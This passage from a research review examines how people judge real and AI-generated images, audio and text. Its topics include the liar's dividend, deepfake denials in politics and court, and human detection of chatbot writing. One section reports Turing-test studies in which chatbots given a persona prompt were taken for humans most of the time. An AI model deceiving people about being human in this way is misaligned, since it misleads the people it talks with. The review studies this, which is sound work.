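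This share still depends on what the picture shows. In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, for example, viewers rejected real nature footage most often. Perhaps a spectacular landscape looks too perfect to be real, or has fewer of the details, such as hands and lettering, that people check for mistakes.

In *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, participants often rejected authentic images that conflicted with their partisan views. Expecting a certain share of images to be fake can't explain this, since that would affect welcome and unwelcome images equally. People seem to use suspicion of fakes as a reason to reject what they would rather not believe, which also helps politicians who falsely call real evidence fake.

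How researchers present the task also affects people's judgments. Kamali and colleagues collected their data on a public website where people could test how well they detect AI-generated images, so visitors arrived expecting fakes. At first they called 63% of images fake on average, but this tendency weakened after only a few images. A deeply held distrust would probably not disappear so quickly, so people more likely arrived with a guess about the test and revised it.

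Even the initial 63% may not be entirely due to bias. For the first few months, the website did not balance real and AI images, and its main collection contained 450 AI images and 149 real ones. Many visitors may have seen mostly fakes at first, in which case answering "fake" more than half the time would have been reasonable.

Being asked to spot fakes also changes how people watch videos. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, 40 people watched 20 five-second clips to describe them, then another 20 to identify the AI-generated ones. In the second task, their eyes rested more briefly on each point of the AI clips and jumped further between points, as if scanning for mistakes. In one clip, a balloon burst while a nearby stick turned into two. People describing the clip mostly watched the balloon, while those looking for AI paid more attention to the stick. The detection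 task always came second, so practice or tiredness may account for some of the difference.

A viewer scanning for mistakes will also find oddities in real footage, such as strange reflections or awkward hands, that nobody would otherwise notice. Laboratory tests may therefore overestimate how often people reject real items in daily life, where they seldom look this closely.

### Whether doubt has grown over the years

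Surveys of trust in news are a poor guide to whether AI has made people more doubtful, partly because they don't measure judgments of authenticity. Adena and colleagues cite the Reuters Institute's annual survey of news audiences, which found that trust in news has been low and falling in many countries since 2015. That decline began years before image generators became widely available, so AI cannot have started it.

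Tests of authenticity from different years are more relevant. In *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023), more than 3,000 people judged images, audio and text. In every country, participants judged most items to be human-made, although half were AI-generated. The political image experiment found the opposite tendency, but the two studies used very different items, so they can't show that attitudes changed between them.

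The best evidence of a change in how people judge real media comes from voice recordings. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 listeners. The fakes came from 138 speech-generation and voice-conversion systems. Listeners recognised 64.1% of the real recordings as real, compared with 72.7% in a similar test in 2021. Their accuracy on fakes stayed about the same.

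Listeners caught about as many fakes as in 2021 but judged more real voices to be fake, which is what would happen if they had grown more suspicious as fakes became harder to detect. Better fakes alone would not produce this pattern. If listeners had kept the same cut-off for calling a voice fake, they would have missed more fakes and recognised real voices as often as before. They would also have missed more fakes if they had kept to a fixed quota of "fake" answers, as listeners seem to have done in the voice-cloning study by Lavan and colleagues.

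Listeners had also become worse at telling real voices from fake ones, since d′ falls when false alarms rise and hits stay level. The change was therefore not only a shift in criterion. Müller and Choong compared different groups of listeners rather than following the same people over time. A difference of under nine points could partly reflect who took part or which real recordings they heard.

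## The liar's dividend: how real evidence gets dismissed as fake

When people doubt genuine recordings, anyone caught on one can more easily deny what it shows. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) named this benefit the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes*. Most of the harms they survey come from fakes that people believe, but the liar's dividend can arise without any fake, as long as the public knows that convincing fakes exist.

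Chesney and Citron describe two ways in which deepfakes help people deny the truth. An accused person can produce altered footage that seems to contradict the accusation, but an expert may expose it. Calling the genuine recording a deepfake is simpler. They predict that the dividend will grow "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes, because such denials will become more credible. They also expect people to welcome the excuse when a recording shows something they would rather not believe.

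The liar's dividend argument claims that awareness of fakes makes people doubt real recordings, and that this doubt benefits those who falsely deny real evidence. Evidence on general doubt after exposure partly supports the first claim, but only a few experiments have tested the second.

### Two ways a false denial can pay

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) distinguishes two strategies for dismissing real evidence as fake. The first, informational uncertainty, is to tell the public that nobody can know what is true any more. For example, when images of police violence in Catalonia spread in 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said he had seen fake photos and asked people to be patient. Voters who want to be accurate may then decide that they can't judge the evidence.

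The second strategy, oppositional rallying, is to blame an enemy. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes" and accused opponents of releasing them to disrupt a ceremony. The accusation gives supporters a reason to stand by him, and they may do so without deciding whether the tapes are real.

Dastis and Fouts both spoke in 2017, before most people had heard of deepfakes. Politicians denied real evidence long before AI, so the question is how much AI adds to the problem.

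### How much doubt is reasonable

Doubting a real video can be sensible. Suppose a rumour says that a mayor took a bribe, and a viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that it is true. If the mayor did take the bribe, the chance that a video of it surfaces is 0.6. If not, any such video must be a fake, and the chance that one appears is only 0.01. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the mayor is guilty once a video has appeared:

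(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.12 / 0.128 ≈ 94%

If fakes become so easy to make that 0.01 rises to 0.2, the same video is much weaker evidence:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43%

Now suppose the mayor calls the video a fake. An innocent mayor would always do so, and a guilty one might do so half the time. The denial then halves the odds of guilt:

| Chance of a fake video if there was no bribe | Belief in guilt after the video | Belief in guilt after the video and a denial |
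|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94% | 88% |
| 0.05 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 43% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 11% |

The denial lowers belief by 6 points when fakes are rare and by 16 when the chance of a fake is 0.2. This is the liar's dividend in its simplest form. In the last row, a video is equally likely to appear whether or not the mayor is guilty, so seeing it leaves belief at 20% until the denial. If guilty mayors always deny, however, the denial carries no information and a careful viewer should ignore it.

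A viewer's belief depends on the fake rate they assume, which may be wrong. If the true rate has risen from 0.01 to 0.05, belief should fall from 94% to 75%. If the viewer thinks the rate is 0.2, their belief will fall to 43%, which is 32 points lower than is justified.

Published figures don't settle how often people should expect content to be fake. According to Full Fact's *What’s the harm?* (2026), AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of what the British fact-checking charity examines. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports that the charity's checks with suspected AI involvement had already risen from four in November 2024 to at least 27 in October 2025. But fact-checkers choose material that looks suspicious or is doing damage, so fakes are probably much more common in their work than in an ordinary feed. In CBS News' *Detecting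 deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026), Hany Farid estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake. Even if he is right, an average for the whole internet is a poor guide to one clip, because someone who applied it everywhere would doubt a trusted broadcaster too much and an anonymous account in wartime perhaps too little.

The rate of fakes is higher for events that many people have reasons to fake. *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* (Chopra, 2026) reports that during the protests in Iran in January 2026, the monitoring group NewsGuard identified seven AI-generated protest videos from both supporters and opponents of the government, with about 3.5 million views in all. Internet restrictions had left few other sources, so some doubt about any new clip was reasonable. But dismissing all the footage would have meant dismissing three videos of dead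 bodies at a forensic centre near Tehran, which journalists confirmed were genuine that same week, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *Iran crackdown* (2026).

A second recording can restore much of the lost confidence. With the fake rate at 0.2, another independent video would raise belief in the mayor's guilt from 43% to 69%. A second clip from the same anonymous account would not do this, because the same person could have faked both.

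### Denials of text reports and of videos

People can invent a written report without any technology, so they should find it easier to believe that a report is false than that a video is. Schiff and colleagues tested this in five survey experiments with 15,287 US adults between February 2021 and November 2022. They used real, potentially offensive remarks by four former politicians, two from each party, which participants either read or watched on video. The researchers then attributed an invented response to the politician and asked participants whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to him or her.

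Two of the experiments, with 2,503 and 4,432 people, compared text with video. The table shows how much more support politicians got, in standard deviations, when they falsely claimed misinformation than when they stayed silent:

| Evidence and strategy | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Text, informational uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Text, oppositional rallying | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Video, informational uncertainty | no reliable gain | no reliable gain |
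| Video, oppositional rallying | no reliable gain | 0.14 |

The gains from denying remarks reported in text were big enough to matter in politics. In 2021, about 44% of people who read only the remarks said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a denial. Denials worked even on people from the opposing party. Only one of the four tests with video found a gain.

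Schiff and colleagues think people trust video more, but they mention another possible reason. In the text condition the politician said only that a story was false, while in the video condition the politician called the footage a deepfake. The deepfake claim may have sounded less plausible because it implies that somebody went to the trouble of making one. Grohmann, Halle and Appel point out in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* that half of the videos were somewhat familiar to participants, so repetition may also have strengthened belief in them. If they are right, real footage that has already spread widely is harder to deny than footage that has just leaked.

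Support for the politician sometimes rose without a clear drop in belief in the scandal. In one experiment, Schiff and colleagues asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the words, and 44% of those who read no response thought so, compared with 35% or 36% of those who read a denial. But three other experiments found no reliable change in belief, so some of the benefit may come from voters who still believe the report but like a politician who fights back.

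It is also unclear how much a claim of misinformation adds to an ordinary denial. In October 2021, Schiff and colleagues gave 2,996 people a text report about a politician, followed by the politician's apology, plain denial or claim of misinformation. Politicians who claimed misinformation got 0.10 standard deviations more support than those who apologized, but only 0.06 more than those who plainly denied the report, a difference that could be chance. They might have gained nearly as much from a plain denial, which they could have made decades ago. However, awareness of fakes may have made plain denials more effective too, and the experiment couldn't test that.

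In a further test, adding a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim removed the gain. The gain was only 0.08, so this is modest evidence that corrections work. In all five experiments, the denial came immediately after the scandal. Outside experiments, a denial may come days later, when people have formed an opinion or forgotten the details.

### A deepfake claim compared with an apology

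Grohmann and colleagues thought it was too early to conclude that denials fail against video. In early 2024, they ran an online experiment in Germany and analysed the answers of 182 people, nearly two-thirds of them students. Each participant watched a genuine clip of a US state politician, either Dade Phelan of Texas or Robin Comey of Connecticut, slurring their words. The researchers asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk, then showed them an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

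| Average rating | After deepfake claim | After apology |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, Phelan (1–7) | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership ability, Comey (1–7) | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Video manipulated, Phelan (1–7) | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Video manipulated, Comey (1–7) | 4.12 | 3.32 |

Across both politicians, leadership ratings were about 4.2 after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology. That difference is about one standard deviation, roughly ten times the gain over an apology that Schiff and colleagues found for text. The two studies used different politicians and outcome measures, but the apology itself is the most likely reason the gap is so large.

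Someone who slurs a speech may be ill or exhausted, and an apology that accepts the video as real makes those explanations harder to believe. The gap therefore reflects both how much the lie helped and how much the apology hurt. If a politician who said nothing had scored 3.8, the lie would have raised the score by 0.4 points and the apology would have lowered it by 0.8. Nobody knows the real figure because, as Grohmann and colleagues acknowledge, every group in the experiment read a response.

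Their analysis suggests that the apology mattered a good deal. Only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings (0.20 of 1.22 points) was associated with a stronger belief that the video was manipulated. The rest must come from something else, and an obvious candidate is a lower opinion of people who admit to being drunk at work. But a single question about manipulation is a noisy measure of that belief, so the true share may be larger.

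In the text experiments by Schiff and colleagues, the average gain from claiming misinformation was about 0.17 compared with silence, but 0.10 compared with an apology. These figures come from different samples, but they suggest that apologising for an offensive remark earned some credit. Confessing to an offence that was still in doubt may have the opposite effect.

Grohmann and colleagues compared denial with an apology because apologizing was once the customary response when a politician was caught on video. Their experiment fairly tests whether lying helps a politician more than confessing, but it can't measure how much more a denial helps than silence, which most earlier experiments measured.

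The question about manipulation may also have created some doubt. Even after the apology, when Phelan had accepted that his video was real, participants gave it an average rating of 4.09, where 4 meant "undecided". The researchers had defined deepfakes for them just before asking, which may have made manipulation seem more likely than it would on social media.

Trust in the media did not differ reliably between the two groups, but with 182 people the experiment could have missed a small drop. Schiff and colleagues also found no reliable effect on media trust in much larger experiments that compared denials with silence. A single false denial seems to change opinions of a politician without making people more doubtful of the news in general.

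### False denials and honest mistakes

The liar's dividend requires someone to know that evidence is real and call it fake. People also call real footage fake by mistake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026), a paper on the war in Sudan, centers on this distinction and describes a fairly clear false denial. In July 2023, after a recording of a conversation leaked, the politician Mubarak Ardol said that his opponents had made it with AI. Later investigations found that it was authentic.

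Mohamed examined 105 of the most-liked comments on Ardol's denial and found that 91.4% expressed distrust of him and 1.9% believed him. Many commenters thought that AI could not have produced the overlapping voices, private jokes and local slang. Others questioned whether he was prominent enough for anyone to fake, in effect making an informal estimate of the fake rate. The most-liked comments do not represent everyone who read the post, and readers who believed Ardol may have had less reason to reply. The argument about overlapping voices would also be weaker now that voice clones have improved.

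In March 2026, during the war with Iran, many people refused to believe genuine videos of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Social media users claimed that he was dead and that a press briefing on 12 March was AI-generated, citing what looked like a sixth finger on one of his hands. Tuquero (2026) traces the rumour for the US fact-checking site PolitiFact in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*. Netanyahu posted a video from a coffee shop in which he held up both hands to show five fingers on each. Sceptics then said that this video was fake too, because his coffee should have spilled.

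BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, reports that the sixth finger was an optical illusion caused by the bulge of his palm. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, nevertheless told users that the hand was a classic AI artifact. Extra fingers were once a useful sign of generated images, so people who had learned to look for them had reason to be suspicious of this frame.

Detection software gave conflicting results on the coffee shop video. The Greek journalist Βλαχάκης (2026) reports in *«Είναι AI»* that one tool rated it 96.9% likely to be AI. GetReal Security, a company that Hany Farid co-founded, found no signs of AI, and researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results. More ordinary evidence was easier to interpret. The café posted its own pictures of the visit, and PolitiFact matched the beams and shelves in the video to earlier footage of the room. These checks are useful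 because a forger would have had to fake several sources consistently.

This was not a liar's dividend in the strict sense, because Netanyahu was telling the truth and still had to prove it. But not everyone who spread the rumour was simply mistaken. One account posted a screenshot of what looked like a statement from his office saying that officials were trying to contact him, but the office's official account showed no such statement. The invented screenshot and an honest misreading of a hand supported the same false conclusion, and readers could not easily tell who was lying and who was mistaken.

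People also had some reason to doubt Israeli footage, even when it was genuine. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) notes that the lab's researchers had earlier found an Israeli-backed campaign that used AI-generated videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government.

Some accusations are hard to classify because nobody has established whether the footage is real. In February 2026, X users cited Grok to claim that a video of a pro-government rally in western Iran was AI-generated. Fars, a news agency linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, denied the claim, according to The New Region's *IRGC-affiliated media denies alleged doctoring of pro-Iranian gov’t protest video* (2026). Fars had an obvious motive to lie, but Grok's verdict also seems to be weak evidence, given its mistake about Netanyahu a month later.

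An accusation can also be too vague to check. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026), drawing on an account by the news agency AFP, reports that after riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign political leaders of amplifying AI-generated images but did not say which images. He may have been right that fakes were circulating, but because he named no image, his remark could make people doubt any picture of the riots, including real ones. Officials who warn about fakes can avoid this by naming the images they mean.

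### The deepfake defence in court

Lawyers can use the same tactic by suggesting that a recording used against their client might be fake, which some call the deepfake defence. In a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers argued that recordings of statements Elon Musk had made at a 2016 conference might be deepfakes, according to Βλαχάκης. The recordings had been on YouTube for years, but the lawyers said Musk's fame made him a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge called the argument deeply troubling and ordered Musk to testify under oath.

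Famous people are more likely to be the targets of fakes, but that is weak evidence against a particular recording of a public event that people had been able to check for years. Convincing deepfakes were also much harder to make in 2016. If famous people could discredit any recording just by being famous, the people whose words matter most would be the hardest to hold to account.

Falsely denying real evidence is riskier in court than on social media, because a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, while a politician who lies in a post risks some embarrassment. If the threat of prosecution discourages guilty people from denying real evidence, the denials that courts still hear deserve more weight.

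Judges can't reject every claim that evidence is fake, because some of these claims are true. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, mention a California court that rejected an AI-generated video of a supposed witness and penalised the people who submitted it. They also cite reports that customers have sent online shops AI-altered pictures of damaged goods to get refunds.

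Tan and colleagues tested how well people can judge this kind of everyday evidence. They collected 200 real photographs of things like cracked screens, spoiled food and dented cars, and had six image generators make a counterpart of each. The 136 untrained participants were right 64.8% of the time. On pictures from the two best generators, they were right 48.5% and 51.0% of the time, about the same as guessing.

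The researchers gave the same task to four AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. None of the models ever called a real photograph fake, so none would have supported a false denial. But they were also of little use to an honest person defending a real photograph, because on average they accepted 94.1% of the best generator's fakes as real. If a picture is equally likely to be a real photograph or a fake from that generator, an answer of "real" raises the probability that it is real from 50% to just 51.5%.

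Other models make the opposite mistake. In the portrait test described earlier, Claude Fable 5 classified more than a fifth of the real photographs as AI. Someone falsely denying that a photograph is real could quote such a model, much as people quoted Grok about Netanyahu. The portraits and the damaged goods are different material, so the results don't show which kind of error a given model would make in a real case. Before using a tool's answer, a court would need to know how often the tool is wrong about real pictures of the kind in dispute.

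Tan and colleagues argue that courts should treat visual evidence as open to challenge and combine trained reviewers, AI screening and records of where files come from. This would protect people from fabricated evidence, but it could also make honest parties pay to prove that real evidence is real, as when a company with good lawyers challenges a customer's photograph. Requiring the challenger to give a specific reason for doubt, beyond the fact that AI exists, would reduce this cost and would have dealt quickly with the argument about Musk.

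### Whether more exposure makes the dividend larger

Chesney and Citron's theory predicts that false denials will become more effective as people see and hear more about AI fakes. No experiment covered here has tested this by varying exposure and then measuring how much a denial helps the person making it. Schiff et al. and Grohmann et al. each tested people in one session and did not show them AI media beforehand.

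The closest test compares the two experiments in which Schiff and colleagues used both text and video. The share of participants who had not heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022. In the second experiment, the gains from dismissing text reports as fake were slightly larger, and one strategy had begun to work against video. At first sight, these results fit the theory that the liar's dividend grows as more people learn about deepfakes.

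That reading is doubtful because the two experiments recruited people through different survey companies, and the second took place just after US elections, when party loyalty may have been unusually strong. The results also don't fit the theory. Awareness of deepfakes should mainly help politicians who say that nobody can know what is real, yet that strategy still failed against video in 2022. Blaming opponents was the strategy that worked, and an election would make it more effective anyway.

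The German experiment found a large effect for video in 2024, but it compared the denial with an apology, and its participants had no loyalty to either politician. These differences alone could explain why the effect appears to rise steadily across the results from 2021, 2022 and 2024.

A direct test would randomly assign people to watch AI-generated or human-made clips for a few weeks, then show everyone a genuine video of a politician in a scandal. Half of each group would read the politician's denial, and the other half would read no response. Researchers would then check whether the denial reduces belief in the video more among people who watched AI clips. If those people doubt the video more than the other group does, but equally with or without a denial, exposure has helped the politician without making a false denial more effective. An experiment that measured only belief in the video,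 without varying whether people read a denial, couldn't distinguish these effects.

The dividend could also shrink with use. Voters who keep hearing real evidence called fake may stop believing such claims, even when they are true. In the example of the mayor, as guilty politicians deny more often, each denial becomes weaker evidence of innocence. But hearing the same denial again could make it more believable, as repetition does for other claims. Both research teams say the effect of repeated denials has yet to be tested.

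## How regular chatbot use changes the way people judge text

Readers who want to know whether a person wrote a text must go by its style and content, since it has no visual flaws such as extra fingers or strange reflections. Chatbot users know that every reply they read is AI-generated, so they get practice that people scrolling past unlabelled AI images do not. This may teach them what AI writing looks like, but it may also make them more likely to believe anything written in the same smooth style.

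### What readers took for signs of a human author

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022), the best-known study of the cues people use to identify AI-written text, predates ChatGPT. In six experiments, 4,600 people read self-descriptions of the kind found on job, dating and home-rental sites, some of them written by language models. In the three main experiments, participants correctly judged whether a person or a model had written the text 50% to 52% of the time. Neither paying them for accuracy nor telling them after each answer whether they were right improved their results.

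Participants agreed with one another more often than they would have by guessing, so they must have relied on some of the same cues. They took first-person pronouns, contractions and family topics as signs of a human author, but first-person pronouns and family topics were about as common in AI texts as in human ones. They also took grammatical errors and long words as signs of AI, although both were more common in human texts.

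Repetition and nonsense were useful cues, since both were more common in AI texts. A separate group of people labelled the texts for these faults without judging who wrote them. A simple rule based on their labels identified the source 58.8% of the time. People who judged the source directly mixed these cues with misleading ones and were right 51.7% of the time.

Jakesch and colleagues then trained software to predict which texts people would judge human, and used it to select AI texts likely to pass as human. New participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of texts written by people. This AI hyperrealism in writing came from selecting texts to match readers' expectations, not from improving the language model.

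### Chatbots that pass for people

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and decides which is the person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran three studies. Two used conversations of up to five minutes, one with 126 students and the other with 158 online workers, and the third used 15-minute conversations with 205 online workers. Some models received a "persona" prompt to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. ELIZA is a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

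| System | Length of conversation | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

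Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its success at passing as human, so manner mattered a great deal. Some judges judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. People seem to have learned what chatbots usually sound like, but this helps them identify chatbots only while chatbots keep sounding that way.

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a person. They conclude that claims of language models passing the test are premature. But the closely related GPT-4o also did badly without a persona in Jones and Bergen's experiments, so the choice of model and prompt could explain much of the disagreement.

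Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a Turing test in Finnish to be harder for a chatbot to pass, because models learn from less Finnish text and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, they report 36 games played with ChatGPT 5.2 in May 2026. Of the judges' final answers, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

Judges did worst when they relied on language. On a scale from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), judgments based on wording, grammar or slang scored −0.35, while those based on signs of a personal self, such as memories or tastes, scored 0.14. When judges relied on language, they most often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. One judge cited a missing comma and a form like "gonna".

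Familiarity with chatbots did not prevent these mistakes. Of the 66 people who signed up for the Finnish study, 83% used language models at least monthly, but only 36 completed it, and the rate among those 36 is unknown. Jones and Bergen tested the connection directly. People who used chatbots more often were not reliably better judges in any of their three studies.

### Frequent users who recognise AI articles

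Longer texts give readers more evidence, but many readers still judge them poorly. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, describes a test in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-generated academic texts and 64% of human ones. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found that 1,054 participants gave AI and human news texts similar ratings when asked whether a machine or a person had written them. This is weak evidence because about 98% of the texts were AI-generated, leaving few human ones for comparison. The reported counts also conflict. The paper says each participant judged at least five texts, which would give over 5,000 judgments, but it reports 2,318.

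*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) reports far better results from a few paid readers. The researchers took 150 articles from US publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and had AI models write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. Readers judged the 300 articles in five batches of 60, each taking an estimated six to eight hours. They were never told which of their answers were right.

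Five of the readers often used language models for writing or editing. Another four, who judged only the first batch, did not use them for writing. The figures for the later batches are calculated from the readers' individual scores:

| Readers | AI articles called AI | Human articles called AI |
|---|---|---|
| Four others, first batch | 56.7% | about 52% |
| Five frequent users, first batch | 92.7% | 3.3% |
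| Five frequent users, four later batches | 85.5% | 6.2% |
| Majority vote of the frequent users, all batches | 99.3% | 0% |

The majority vote was wrong about one article in 300. Voting helps a lot when judges make different mistakes. If five people are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 99% of the time.

The frequent users looked for different things. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, especially words that AI models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, including "not only ... but also" and lists of exactly three things. They also mentioned flawless grammar, a lack of surprises, and quotations that all sounded alike. One reader noticed the repeated names, and more than 60% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did include an Emily or a Sarah.

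The other four readers suspected any fancy word or neutral tone, so they mistook many human articles for AI writing. They also believed that people write more grammatically than AI, when the reverse was true. They were still almost as confident as the frequent users, at 4.0 out of 5 compared with 4.4.

Even the skilled readers had weaknesses. One relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude. In the Claude batch, this reader recognised 80% of the AI articles, down from 97% in the first batch, and mislabelled 30% of the human articles as AI. Another took slang and contractions as signs of human writing, much as the Finnish judges did. This reader recognised only 5 of 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none of the 30 it wrote after the researchers told it how to avoid the usual giveaways. The readers' majority vote was still right about every article in that last batch.

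Newer models' writing still contains traces of AI authorship. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading AI models can correctly classify a single text as human or AI writing.

### Practice or selection

The comparison between frequent users and others may overstate the effect of practice, because Russell and colleagues chose their frequent users partly for their accuracy. They first tested five people, and only one did well, a freelance editor who used ChatGPT daily. They then recruited ten more people who often used language models, had edited AI text and worked as writers or editors. Five of the ten passed a test of five hard articles, and four of those then got at least 90% of the first batch right. The other six recruits took no further part.

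The 92.7% in the table is inflated because it comes from the batch used to choose the readers. The later batches are a fairer test, and the chosen readers were still right about 90% of the time, so their skill was real. These results don't show how they acquired it.

A better comparison includes the recruits who failed the short test. Four of the ten experienced recruits were highly accurate, compared with none of the four other readers. If experience made no difference, a split this favourable to the experienced group would still happen about one time in five. The test may have rejected some good judges, so the share among experienced people could be higher than four in ten.

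Of the four poor judges, one used chatbots daily but worked in finance and operations, while the other three worked with text but seldom or never used chatbots. Perhaps neither chatbot use nor work with text is enough alone, and people learn most by correcting AI prose line by line. Or perhaps people with a good sense of style find it easier both to get such work and to notice AI wording.

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people randomly assigned to get feedback after each answer learned to tell AI texts from human ones. Because the assignment was random, the result suggests that practice can produce the skill, regardless of talent. But chatbot users only see more AI writing, without feedback to correct their mistakes. To test whether this exposure is enough, researchers would have to randomly assign people to write with a chatbot for some weeks and test them before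 and after.

Jones and Bergen's finding that chatbot use made no difference may not contradict these results. Their judges read messages of at most 300 characters, and the most successful chatbots were imitating a slangy teenager. Someone who recognises AI by its stock phrases and cheerful conclusions would find few of them in such messages. Jones and Bergen also asked how often people used chatbots, which doesn't separate those who edit AI prose from those who ask for recipes.

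### Whether well-written answers seem truer

Recognising AI writing doesn't stop people from believing it. Most chatbot users know their answers come from an AI, but they still need to judge whether those answers are correct. Smooth writing could mislead them, because statements that are easier to process can seem truer.

Longer explanations can make people more confident in an answer without making them better at judging whether it is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 US adults estimated how likely a model's answers to quiz questions were to be correct. For some participants, the researchers varied the explanation given with each answer. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest responses, about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

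People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 if people were guessing. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

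Long explanations made people more inclined to judge answers correct (a shift in criterion) but left their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones (their sensitivity) about the same. However, this finding concerns credibility rather than authenticity, and length is not the same as fluency. A longer explanation also gives more reasons, which someone who doesn't know the subject can sensibly treat as evidence.

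Participants in the experiments also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but the choice of questions may have contributed to this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so two of the models were right only about half the time. People used to a chatbot that is usually right would have overestimated these models even if their general view of chatbots was accurate. The effect of length doesn't have this problem, because the researchers balanced the types of explanation across the questions.

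People were also less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, they found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Medical answers are the most worrying case. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took patients' questions from an online health service and compared the doctors' replies with answers from GPT-3. Four physicians had sorted the AI answers by accuracy. In the first of three experiments, participants tried to tell AI answers from doctors' answers and did no better than guessing. In the second, 96 people rated answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them:

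| Source of the answer | Trustworthiness | How well readers understood it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 3.85 | 3.97 |
| AI, high accuracy | 4.26 | 4.58 |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.06 | 4.48 |

Readers trusted the less accurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers; the difference between 4.06 and 3.85 could be due to chance. Readers also found the AI answers easier to understand, which fits the idea that people trust clear writing more. Some of the doctors' replies were hasty and full of typing errors, such as "circulaiton".

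But the experiment doesn't show that clear writing caused the trust, because the answers also differed in what they said. Testing that would require clearer and less clear versions of the same advice. The "low accuracy" label also covered answers that most of the physicians marked "maybe", so some were doubtful rather than wrong. Other physicians who compared all the AI answers with the doctors' replies, without knowing the source, found no reliable difference in accuracy.

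People in a newer study were better at noticing bad advice. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to rate 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and rashes. Participants trusted inaccurate answers about two points less than accurate ones on a seven-point scale, and whether the tone was confident or hesitant made little difference. On average, 23% of participants agreed that an inaccurate answer was accurate, compared with 75% for accurate answers.

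The order of the answers may have helped participants spot the inaccurate one. Each problem had three answers, and the inaccurate one was always numbered second. Because Denecke and Gabarron did not shuffle the answers, participants had probably just read sound advice on the same problem. Someone asking a chatbot a real question would not have that advice for comparison. Even so, 36% accepted the inaccurate answer about a headache with disturbed vision, symptoms that can be a sign of something serious.

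### When people and chatbots write alike

The cues that skilled readers rely on work only while people and AI models write differently. Words that AI models favour can enter human writing when people let a chatbot edit their drafts, or when they pick up its phrases from reading its output every day. Russell and colleagues took their human examples from reputable publications but acknowledge that some of those articles could include AI edits.

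People used words like "delve" and "crucial" long before chatbots did, but such words already lead readers to mistake human writing for AI. When the skilled readers wrongly called a human article AI, they mentioned vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, typically because the author had used one of these words.

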